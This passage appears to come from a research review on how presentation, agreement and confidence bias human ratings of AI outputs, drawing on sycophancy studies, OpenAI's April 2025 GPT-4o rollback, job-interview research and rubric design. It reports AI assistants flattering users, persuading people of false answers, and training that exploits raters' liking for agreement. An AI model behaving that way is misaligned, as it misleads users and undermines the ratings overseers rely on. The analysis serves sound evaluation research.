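| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26. But neither sycophantic persona got significantly better ratings than the baseline. If users simply rewarded agreement, the strongly sycophantic persona should have been rated well above the others.

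One reason may be that the baseline was already quite sycophantic. It matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions, where a neutral model would match it half the time. Participants also rated their satisfaction with the baseline at 4.41 out of 5 on average, which left little room for a more flattering persona to score higher. With about 50 people per persona, the study could also have missed a small difference.

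The results do not show that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the accuracy figures came from separate tests. The instructions changed the conversation's tone as well as the amount of agreement, so participants may have disliked the disagreement itself or only the way the objective persona expressed it. A persona that disagreed more warmly might have kept its accuracy without losing approval, but Naveed and Fain did not test one.

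The objective persona also made participants less confident in their views more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Some doubt may be healthy on a contested policy question, but people may not enjoy it or rate the assistant that caused it highly.

In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one persona. Those who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to each draft on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. Although the objective persona gave franker feedback, an AI grader detected no difference in the quality of the final emails on these easy tasks.

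### Agreement with the user

Agreement is part of an answer's content, so it is only sometimes a rating problem. A good assistant agrees with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that goes beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. It distorts ratings when it leads people to rate an answer higher than it deserves.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments on personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in a study with hypothetical situations and in one with live conversations. Unlike the voice experiments, these studies measured ratings of response quality, which are close to what a developer would collect. However, the raters were the people whose side the AI took. Someone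 rating another person's conversation has less reason to feel flattered and may be less affected.

Users also prefer sycophantic assistants when they can compare them with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Given the choice, 54.6% continued with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice. These participants seem to have distinguished liking an assistant from valuing its advice.

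Agreement can also make people more confident in their own answers. In the self-diagnosis experiment, confirmation raised participants' confidence by 0.96 points on the seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the imbalance as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits an existing belief. But the small average drop combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The difference in confidence alone is not clear proof of bias, since many participants changed their minds when contradicted.

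Evidence from the preference data that developers use for training is weaker. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena, and considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so some of the apparent preference for flattery probably reflects a preference for correct answers.

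Even a modest preference can change a model if training acts on it. Shapira and colleagues, whose work *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also summarises, analysed when this happens. In their model, the direction in which training first moves the AI depends on the covariance between agreement and reward, meaning how far the two rise and fall together across the answers the AI already gives. If each answer either agrees with the user or doesn't, this covariance is

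p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing answers − average reward for other answers)

where p is the share of answers that agree before training. Suppose 60% of answers agree and they earn 0.5 more reward on average. The result is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12, which is positive, so training initially makes agreement more common. If the average rewards are equal, the result is zero and training has no first-order effect on agreement.

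The formula applies whether or not the extra reward is deserved. If agreeing answers receive higher rewards because most users in the data were right, the model may still learn to agree with users who are wrong. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the problem if the raters had the same preference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

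OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Besides the new thumbs signal, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data still had some use, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

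OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. In the small user trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Like the new training signal, all of these can reward an agreeable model, so the trial could miss sycophancy.

The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI later called its decision to launch despite their doubts "the wrong call" and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

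OpenAI did not report how much the thumbs data contributed, so the episode is stronger evidence about the limits of user trials than about training.

### Accepting answers from an assistant that is always wrong

Ratings of a sycophantic assistant show that people like it, but not whether they believe its false statements. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured belief directly, using questions with known answers.

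Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, a helpful advisor always argued for the correct answer, an unhelpful one for the wrong answer, and a mixed one argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. In the fifth, every advisor disagreed with the participant. The researchers warned participants that the advisor might be wrong.

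The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer in that final conversation. In the first two experiments, the final question was one they had been unsure about, and the AI was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI was always wrong.

| Experiment | Helpful advisor | Mixed advisor | Unhelpful advisor |
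|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no correct answers given | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: correct answers given | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no correct answers given | 38% | – | 48% |

When people learned the correct answers, they relied less on an advisor that had misled them. Without that information, four consecutive wrong answers had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it. The higher figure for the unhelpful advisor in the last row could easily be due to chance.

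In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, people felt confident about the questions and the AI had no track record yet. They adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was true and 57% when it was false. In the final conversation of Experiment 1, where they were unsure, the rates were 76% for true answers and 82% for false ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. People seem to need some knowledge of their own to notice that an argument is wrong.

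How the AI presented its answer also mattered. In part of Experiment 3, participants saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The hint changed their minds 17% of the time in the final trial, compared with 42% when the AI argued for its answer in conversation. The conversation differed from the hint in giving reasons as well as in delivery, so the gap is not purely a presentation effect. But the AI's answer was false in all of these trials, so its reasons should not have persuaded participants.

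A fourth experiment compared the AI with human advisors who had the same task. People ended up with the assigned answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of those with a human. In the final conversation, the AI succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, while human advisors succeeded 65% and 33% of the time. Participants also rated the AI as more likeable and reliable. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, although Jones and colleagues did not vary it deliberately.

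People distinguished the helpful advisor from the unhelpful one somewhat better in their ratings than in their decisions. In Experiment 2, participants noticed that the unhelpful advisor made more mistakes, rating how often it was wrong at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the helpful one. But they did not rate it significantly less reliable, and they followed it just as often. In Experiment 1, where correct answers were available, participants rated the unhelpful advisor's reliability at 2.5, compared with 4.1 for the helpful one, and liked it less.

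These persuasion rates do not predict how often ordinary raters accept wrong answers. Most participants in the first three experiments were psychology students without access to sources, and the AI was trying to mislead them. Raters who can look things up should do better. But the results suggest that raters will not learn to spot a model's errors from experience with it if nobody tells them when they were wrong.

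### How well the evidence supports each effect on ratings

Agreement is the best supported of the three effects. In two experiments, people gave sycophantic responses higher quality scores. In other studies, most people chose sycophantic assistants over a more objective one or rated them higher. The effect appears modest, and the baseline results suggest that extra flattery adds little when a model is already agreeable. None of these studies directly shows that agreement makes independent raters mark false statements as true.

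There is good evidence that people rate an assistant with a more challenging persona lower on respect, satisfaction and trust. An effect on accuracy ratings can only be inferred, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks and did not distinguish the effect of a persona's tone from that of its willingness to disagree.

Voice clearly affects which agent people like, and may affect which of two similar options they choose. Its effect on accuracy ratings is mostly inferred from those findings. The Mandarin experiment suggests that a commanding voice could make false information more acceptable, but it was very small. In the larger self-diagnosis experiment, people trusted one voice more but were no more likely to follow its advice.

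## What research on structured job interviews found

Job interviewers also have to judge people largely by how they present themselves. Applicants choose what to mention and how to say it, and an interviewer can check few of their claims on the spot. Psychologists call applicants' efforts to shape the interviewer's image of them impression management. These efforts can be verbal, such as talking up achievements or agreeing with the interviewer's opinions, or nonverbal, such as smiling and making eye contact. They resemble the confidence, agreement and warmth that sway people who rate AI outputs.

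Interview researchers have decades of comparisons between looser and stricter ways of judging applicants, and they can often find out how well those applicants later did at work. People who study AI ratings mostly lack both kinds of evidence.

### The 15 components of structure

In 1997, Campion, Palmer and Campion defined structure as anything meant to improve an interview as a measuring tool, either by standardising it or by helping interviewers decide what to ask and how to score the answers. They listed 15 components, seven about the interview's content and eight about evaluation, meaning how interviewers score the answers.

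Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, reviewed 103 articles published from 1997 to 2010 and recorded which components appeared in the 104 interviews the articles described.

| Component | Share of interviews |
|---|---|
| **Content** | |
| Base the questions on an analysis of the job | 71% |
| Ask every applicant the same questions | 74% |
| Limit prompts and follow-up questions | 27% |
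| Use better types of question, such as asking what applicants did in a past situation | 78% |
| Hold a longer interview or ask more questions | 19% |
| Control what other information interviewers have about the applicant | 17% |
| Take no questions from the applicant until afterwards | 6% |
| **Evaluation** | |
| Rate each answer separately or use several scales | 71% |
| Use anchored scales, whose points have descriptions or examples | 66% |
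| Take detailed notes | 19% |
| Use more than one interviewer | 45% |
| Use the same interviewers for all applicants | 13% |
| Don't discuss applicants between interviews | 4% |
| Train the interviewers | 52% |
| Combine scores by formula instead of by judgment | 11% |

The average interview had about six components, split almost evenly between content and evaluation. The true average may be higher, because authors don't always describe everything they did. One team said it had used 11 components but described only seven.

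Studies of "structured interviews" are therefore mostly tests of a few popular components, such as shared questions, separate scores and anchored scales. They are weak evidence about rarely used components, some of which could matter a great deal for rating AI outputs. For example, very few of these interviews prohibited interviewers from discussing applicants between interviews or used a formula to combine scores.

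### How well interviews predict job performance

The validity of an interview usually means the correlation between interviewers' scores and a measure of job performance, typically a supervisor's rating. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) restate their estimates from a year earlier of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews had the highest average validity of all the selection methods the paper compared, ahead of job knowledge tests (0.40) and tests of general cognitive ability (0.31).

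Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. On these estimates, structured interviews account for about 18% of the variance in job performance and unstructured ones for about 4%.

Validity also varies widely between settings. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that about one structured interview in ten has a validity below 0.18, no better than the average unstructured interview. According to SIOP, the professional society for this branch of psychology, structured interviews are used to measure many different qualities, which may explain some of the variation.

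Both estimates are lower than the 0.51 and 0.38 in an influential 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, mainly because of a disagreement about range restriction. Suppose a company interviews 100 applicants and hires the 20 with the highest scores. It can later compare scores with job performance only for those 20. Their scores barely differ, so the correlation among them may be weak even if the interview was good at telling strong applicants from poor ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would have been for all 100.

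Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas for this adjustment but argue that earlier reviewers applied them to the wrong studies. The reviewers took the size of the adjustment from studies of real applicants and applied it to every study. In about 80% of studies, however, researchers had tested current employees. The company had hired them on other grounds, so their scores usually varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no adjustment unless there is a sound basis for estimating its size.

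### The case that unstructured interviews are just as good

In *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (2013), Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt had reached a very different conclusion. They reanalysed data from *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, a large review by McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994). The data included 106 correlations between interview ratings and job performance for structured interviews and 39 for unstructured ones. The table shows how the comparison changed with each adjustment. All the adjusted estimates also allow for error in the performance measure.

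| Estimate | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Oh and colleagues, no adjustment | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Older adjustment for range restriction | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Newer adjustment for range restriction | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Newer adjustment, plus publication bias | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 estimates | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The older adjustment assumes that a company hires strictly by interview score. The newer one assumes that it also weighs other information, which is more realistic. The newer method first estimates how much hiring narrowed the spread of people's true scores, meaning the scores they would get if the interview had no measurement error:

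true-score spread² = [observed spread² − (1 − reliability)] / reliability

Each spread is the standard deviation among people the company hired, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Oh and colleagues used an observed spread of 0.68 for both types of interview. Structured interviews had a reliability of 0.84, so the formula gives a true-score spread of 0.60. Unstructured interviews had a reliability of 0.71, which gives 0.49. Because the formula implies that hiring narrowed the true scores more for unstructured interviews, the correction roughly triples their validity, from 0.19 to 0.56, while it roughly doubles the validity of structured interviews.

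Schmidt's 2016 update of the 1998 review also found structured and unstructured interviews almost equally valid, after a similar change in method. But the result depends on applying one figure for the observed spread of scores to all the studies, a practice Sackett and colleagues criticise. In Oh and colleagues' data, an average of 73% of the correlations came either from studies of existing employees or from studies in which interviewers could see other test scores. If the range of scores was hardly narrowed in many of these studies, the adjustment is too large and exaggerates the validity of unstructured interviews the most.

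Publication bias could also favour structured interviews, since researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished. Oh and colleagues used a statistical method that checks published results for a lopsided pattern and fills in studies that seem to be missing. It added 19 studies of structured interviews and none of unstructured ones, which lowered the estimate for structured interviews to 0.45. The method can't confirm that the missing studies exist, and Oh and colleagues present 0.45 as a test of how sensitive the result is, not as a corrected estimate.

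In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) argues that range restriction affects existing employees more than Sackett and colleagues allow, because people tend to end up in jobs that suit their abilities and employers select for ability indirectly through education and interviews. Kulikowski also objects that Sackett and colleagues did not account for job complexity, and that their estimate for structured interviews comes from 105 studies, compared with 884 for cognitive ability. These objections mostly concern whether structured interviews should rank above ability tests. They are weaker as a defence of unstructured interviews, although Kulikowski does point out that there is no single standard "structured interview" for a manager to adopt.

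Structured interviews are probably better predictors than unstructured ones, but it is hard to say by how much. Their correlations are higher before any adjustment. The two types could be equally valid only if range restriction lowered the correlations for unstructured interviews much more, and Oh and colleagues inferred that it did from a formula instead of observing it.

### Why structured interviews might predict better

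Part of the advantage of structured interviews may come from reliability alone. Schmidt and Zimmerman, cited by Oh and colleagues, calculated that the average of three or four unstructured interviews would be about as valid as one structured interview. If reliability were the whole explanation, a developer could get the same benefit by collecting more ratings for each AI answer. But averaging would not remove a bias that raters share, such as interviewers' preference for charming applicants.

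Another explanation is that structured interviews ask more relevant questions. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that the match between what an interview measures and what the job requires is a key reason for high validity. Interviewers are more likely to achieve that match if they base their questions on an analysis of the job. If so, choosing good criteria for rating AI answers may matter as much as applying them consistently.

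Hough and Oswald also point out that likability can raise both an applicant's interview score and a supervisor's later rating of the same person. This would make the interview look more valid than it is, because the supervisor's rating used to check it has a similar bias. The same could happen with AI ratings if confident prose also impresses the expert who provides the reference standard.

### How much structure reduces the effect of impression management

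In *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009) combined earlier studies to find how strongly applicants' tactics were related to interviewers' ratings. Their finding is the one from interview research closest to the problem of AI ratings. The table gives the correlations, as Levashina and colleagues report them, and the share of the variance in ratings each represents.

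| Tactics | Correlation, low structure | Correlation, high structure | Variance, low structure | Variance, high structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.27 | 0.17 | 7.3% | 2.9% |
| Nonverbal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 16% | 9% |

The share of variance explained by verbal tactics was about 60% smaller in highly structured interviews, and the share explained by nonverbal tactics was 44% smaller. More than half of the nonverbal share remained, perhaps because interviewers still see applicants' faces and hear their voices, however carefully they score the answers.

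These figures compare different studies, so the structured interviews may also have differed in the jobs or applicants involved. Nor is all of the variance necessarily bias, since good applicants may also present themselves well. But if presentation varies independently of quality, the earlier equation for a single rating gives its share of the variance as

weight² × V(presentation) / total variance of the ratings

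Presentation's share of the variance in ratings could fall because interviewers give presentation less weight, because applicants differ less in how they present themselves, or because true quality accounts for more of the variance. A reduction in random error can't explain the fall, since it would make the total variance smaller and presentation's share larger.

In their own analysis of interviews with at least some structure, Levashina and colleagues found that self-promotion had the strongest correlation with ratings, at 0.26. Nonverbal tactics came next at 0.18. Tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery and agreement, had a correlation of 0.13, and defensive tactics, such as apologies, 0.12. Tactics aimed at the interviewer were therefore associated with less than 2% of the variance in ratings, compared with about 7% for self-promotion.

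Self-promotion may be hard to separate from a good answer, because an interviewer who asks about a past success is asking the applicant to describe an achievement, and a well-described achievement deserves some credit. In four studies, applicants promoted themselves 0.48 standard deviations more when asked about past behaviour than when asked about hypothetical situations. The type of question can therefore change which tactics an interviewer has to deal with.

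Levashina and colleagues cite research in which almost all applicants used some form of impression management, even in structured interviews. Applicants used less of it in interviews for promotion, probably because the employer could check their claims straight away. This fits the suggestion that raters of AI answers rely less on presentation when they can easily check the facts. In another study, self-promotion had no significant effect on ratings in longer interviews, perhaps because the interviewer had more information.

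First impressions can also persist through the structured part of an interview. Levashina and colleagues describe research by Barrick, Swider and Stewart in which interviewers' impressions from the opening small talk were related to their later ratings in practice interviews and to real job offers. They suggest that interviewers standardise, shorten or drop the small talk.

### Structuring the questions without structuring the scoring

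Comparing average ratings across groups can also suggest whether irrelevant features influence interviewers, but the evidence is imperfect because groups may also differ in relevant experience. Levashina and colleagues describe a 1998 review of 31 studies in which Huffcutt and Roth found that interviewers rated White applicants about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than Black and Hispanic applicants. The gap was 0.32 standard deviations in interviews with little structure and 0.23 in highly structured ones.

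Levashina and colleagues then looked only at structured interviews. In 11 studies from before 1996, applicants from racial minorities and women scored 0.20 standard deviations lower on average. In 10 later studies, which also covered disability, the difference was close to zero. The later interviews didn't have significantly more components of structure, but interviewers in the earlier studies more often rated applicants only at the end instead of after each question. Waiting until the end may leave more room for a halo effect. Much else could have changed between the two periods, so this comparison suggests that rating after each question helps but doesn't establish it.

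Kutcher and Bragger provided more direct evidence in a 2004 study of bias against overweight applicants. According to Levashina and colleagues, structuring only the content of the interview reduced the bias, and structuring the evaluation as well eliminated it. This is one study of one kind of bias, and a bias too small to detect may have remained. But it suggests that asking everyone the same questions is not enough to remove the bias if interviewers can still score the answers however they like.

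Pairwise comparisons of AI models have a similar gap. On Chatbot Arena, both models answer the same prompt, which is one of the most common components of a structured interview. But voters can choose the winner for any reason, including the length or tone of its response. If the result from job interviews applies here, standard prompts alone won't fully remove the presentation effect.

### What a structured interview can miss

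Fixed questions may leave out information that would come up in a freer conversation. Studies of how well interviewers judge personality have conflicting results on this. Barrick, Patton and Haugland found that interviewers' personality ratings correlated more strongly with students' self-ratings after a structured interview (0.37) than after an unstructured one (0.22). Blackman found the opposite, with an average correlation between interviewers' ratings and applicants' self-ratings of 0.61 after unstructured interviews and 0.50 after structured ones. For ratings by the applicants' close friends, the figures were 0.56 and 0.43.

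One possible reason is that a freer conversation may give people more chances to show what they are like. Blackman's interviewers asked about four follow-up questions on average in the unstructured interviews, and fewer than one in the structured ones. Neither study tested whether interviewers could predict job performance, and a person's self-rating is an imperfect measure of personality. Still, structure seems most likely to help when interviewers know in advance what they need to measure. For example, OpenAI's expert testers might have had nowhere to record their vague doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o if their rating form had only fixed criteria.

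Interviews can also be too structured, if the structure removes the influence of skills that matter for the job. Levashina and colleagues give the example of restaurant servers and casino staff, who have to make a good impression in short meetings with customers. An applicant's ability to charm an interviewer is relevant evidence for these jobs, but usually not for an engineering job. They also distinguish honest impression management, such as describing a real achievement clearly, from inventing or exaggerating one. A widely used questionnaire on self-promotion mixes the two, with one item on whether applicants described their skills attractively and another on whether they made events sound better than they were.

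There is some evidence that impression management is related to real ability. Levashina and colleagues cite a study in which applicants' use of it was related to both interpersonal and technical job performance. Even faking might not always make interviews less valid. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) explain that some theorists expect faking to reduce validity, while others think the abilities it requires may also help people do the job. In a chapter on the social side of interviews, Melchers, Ingold and colleagues describe the evidence on whether self-presentation harms validity as limited.

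However, interviewers seem to give impression management too much credit. Barrick and colleagues found that it correlated about three times as strongly with interview ratings as with job performance ratings. Even the correlation with job performance may be too high, since impression management can also influence supervisors' ratings. It probably reflects some real skill, but not enough to justify its full effect on interview scores.

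### What carries over to rating AI

The evaluation components carry over most easily because they address limits that interviewers share with people who rate AI outputs. Both are prone to the halo effect and can apply different standards to different candidates or answers. Separate scores, anchored scales and a fixed way of combining scores should help in either case. The content components need more adaptation. The equivalent of analysing a job is working out what a good answer to a particular kind of request requires, and the equivalent of asking every candidate the same questions is giving every model the same prompts.

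The size of the improvement is less likely to carry over. Most interview studies involve a conversation with one person, while someone rating AI outputs usually reads a text and may be able to look up the facts. A reader also doesn't see smiles or eye contact, the kind of tactics that kept more of their influence in structured interviews. Rating a voice assistant is closer to interviewing someone.

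Interviewers make a harder kind of judgment than people who rate AI outputs, so an interview validity of 0.42 can't be used to predict the validity of AI ratings. Interviewers have to predict how a person will perform over months or years, which also depends on things they cannot see, such as the person's future manager. Someone who rates an AI answer for accuracy is judging the work itself and could, in principle, find every error in it. Ratings do involve prediction when a developer uses ratings of a few hundred answers to decide whether a model is safe or useful in general. Even perfectly accurate ratings of those answers could then lead to the wrong decision if real users ask for different things.

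Developers may also face a form of range restriction. When they compare several strong models, nearly all the answers may be good, so true quality varies little while style still varies a lot. In the earlier example, quality, presentation and random error each contributed a variance of 1, and a rating's correlation with true quality was 0.58. If all the answers are better and the variance in quality falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.33, even though raters are no more biased. Presentation then accounts for 44% of the variance in ratings instead of 33%. A protocol that worked well on a mix of good and bad answers should therefore be retested on answers of similar quality.

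The biggest difference between job interviews and ratings of AI outputs is that nobody optimises applicants against interviewers on a large scale. Applicants may rehearse, read advice and look up likely questions, but most learn little about why an interviewer liked or rejected them. RLHF repeatedly pushes the model towards whatever scores well, so it can exploit a small bias far more thoroughly than an applicant could.

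Reducing a bias may not be enough, as the earlier formula for agreement shows. Suppose the example model agrees with users 60% of the time, and a structured protocol cuts the extra reward for agreement from 0.5 to 0.2. The covariance falls from 0.12 to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is still positive, so training would still at first make agreement more common, though with a weaker push.

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had a single clear criterion, correctness, but they still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Interview researchers haven't tested anything comparable, because applicants don't go through thousands of rounds of training against the same scoring method.

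## Writing the criteria before seeing the answers

Just as an employer can base interview questions on an analysis of the job, people who rate AI outputs can base their criteria on the user's request. They list what a good answer would have to do, and finalize the list before anyone sees an answer.

### Deriving criteria from the task

A rubric is a written list of the criteria that raters check an answer against. For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote rubrics of 2 to 10 yes-or-no items from the request alone. Each item covers a single requirement, so raters never have to give one mark for two things. Some requirements are explicit, such as "list three reasons", and others are implicit. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither. Two experts drafted each rubric independently. A senior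 reviewer then merged the drafts, kept the consensus items, and removed any that were vague, redundant or unrelated to the request.

*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on everyday digital work, describes a similar process in which at least three people must agree at every step. They also decide how to check each item. Arithmetic can be checked from the answer alone, and factual claims can be checked against the web pages the answer cites. Raters need to use their judgment only for the rest, such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs. This sorting should reduce presentation effects, because a confident tone can't change the result of an arithmetic check.

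Each item should also make sense by itself. *Rubricon* (2026) gives the example of an item about the largest fall in value of "the risk-averse stock". A rater who sees only that item can't tell which stock to check. An item that asks for an approach "not listed above" no longer refers to the right approaches once someone shuffles the list.

### A worked example

Suppose a user writes, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. From the question alone, a pharmacist could write the five items in the table below.

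Raters then see two answers. One is confident and wrong:

"Absolutely. Ibuprofen is one of the most thoroughly studied painkillers in the world, and it targets the inflammation behind back pain. You can take 400 mg up to three times a day, with food to protect your stomach. For milder pain, paracetamol also works well."

The other is plain and right:

"Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has said you can. Together they can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer, but ask a pharmacist first."

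| Item | Confident answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it advise against ibuprofen unless the user's doctor has approved it? | No | Yes |
| Does it explain that the combination can cause serious bleeding? | No | Yes |
| Does it suggest a painkiller that is usually safer with warfarin, such as paracetamol? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it tell the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor? | No | Yes |
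| Does it name a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care, such as black stools? | No | No |

The plain answer wins four items to one. The list also shows that it left out the warning signs, which a rater who simply preferred it might have missed.

Now suppose a rater reads the answers first, likes the confident one and then has to name criteria. The rater might choose whether the answer gives a dose, explains how the drug works and says how to protect the stomach. All three sound sensible for medical advice, and the confident answer meets all of them while the other meets none. The rater need not be dishonest to do this, because most answers have some merits and anyone who already has a favourite can easily come up with criteria that match its merits.

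### When people need to see answers first

The main objection to setting the criteria first is that people often don't know what they want until they see some answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports a study in which people graded AI outputs while building automatic checks for them. Participants had to grade some outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Five of them added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour. The paper's term for both changes is "criteria drift".

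Adding a criterion may be an improvement, but reinterpreting one to suit the model is closer to the problem in the warfarin example. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, and raised the question of how much these changes depended on the particular outputs they saw.

Practice answers can avoid this problem. *EverydayBench* tests its criteria on good and bad pilot outcomes and revises them until valid alternatives pass and known faults lose marks. Zhang and colleagues also tested their rubrics on answers set aside for this. Rubric writers can therefore learn from real answers, as long as raters won't be scoring those same answers. The practice answers should preferably come from several models, so that the revised criteria don't favour one model's way of answering.

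After that, the list should stay fixed. If raters find an unforeseen fault during the real ratings, they can check every answer for it, including those they have already scored. The developer can then report the results with and without the extra item.

### What RubricBench shows

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers that Zhang and colleagues picked from existing preference datasets because they were hard to judge. They kept a pair if the request was complex, if the reasoning contained hidden mistakes, or if the worse answer looked better. The worse answer counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted, or more confident or professional in tone.

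Two people experienced in evaluating language models then judged 100 randomly chosen pairs, using either the human-written rubrics or rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. The table shows how often they and several AI judges chose the better answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Judge | Pairs | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 100 | – | 61% | 92% |
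| Gemini, same pairs | 100 | – | 54% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1,147 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,147 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1,147 | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |

On the 100 shared pairs, the choice of rubric affected accuracy much more than the choice of judge. A human-written rubric raised accuracy by about 30 points for both human judges and Gemini, while the human judges beat Gemini by only 7 to 9 points when both used the same rubric.

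However, the two people never judged the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell from the study whether rubrics help people at all. The human-written rubrics helped a great deal if the two would have been right 60% of the time unaided, but if they would have been right 90% of the time, good rubrics added almost nothing and bad ones did a lot of harm. The AI judges did much better with human-written rubrics than with none, but people may not benefit in the same way. Rubrics would also help judges less on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose these pairs to mislead anyone judging superficially.

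The "better" answer in each pair is the one that people preferred in the original dataset, so 92% partly measures agreement between two groups of people. Matching the original choices is still a fairly demanding standard, because in pairs where the worse answer looked better, the original raters had not been swayed by its appearance. Each of the two people also worked with both kinds of rubric and may have remembered some pairs. That could have narrowed or widened the gap, though it is unlikely to explain all 31 points.

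### Scoring one criterion at a time

The halo effect can occur even with a good list of criteria. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman faced this problem early in his career, when the Israeli army asked him to improve its interview for assessing recruits for combat. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he recalls that the existing interview was almost useless as a predictor. He chose six traits that mattered in combat and wrote factual questions about each. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving to the next, so that an early impression would be less likely to affect later scores.

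The interviewers objected that this left no room for their intuition. Kahneman relented and told them to finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving one overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old overall judgments had. To his surprise, the new overall score did just as well as the sum, and he gave the two equal weight.

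Kahneman changed the questions as well as the scoring, so his account doesn't show how much the separate scores contributed. But it suggests that an overall judgment is more useful when the rater considers the parts first. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that workers gave different overall scores when they marked errors first.

Raters who have read the whole answer already have an impression of it, even if they score the items carefully and in order. In the mismatched-answer check, raters had separate questions for each error and still showed a halo effect. A stricter method is to collect the ratings for each criterion in a separate task.

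*RankME* (2018) tested this with 300 short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Crowd workers rated naturalness, informativeness and overall quality either together in one task or in separate tasks. With six-point scales, the correlation between naturalness and overall quality fell from 0.54 in the joint task to −0.01 in the separate tasks. With two other rating methods, it fell from 0.44 to −0.03 and from 0.28 to −0.04.

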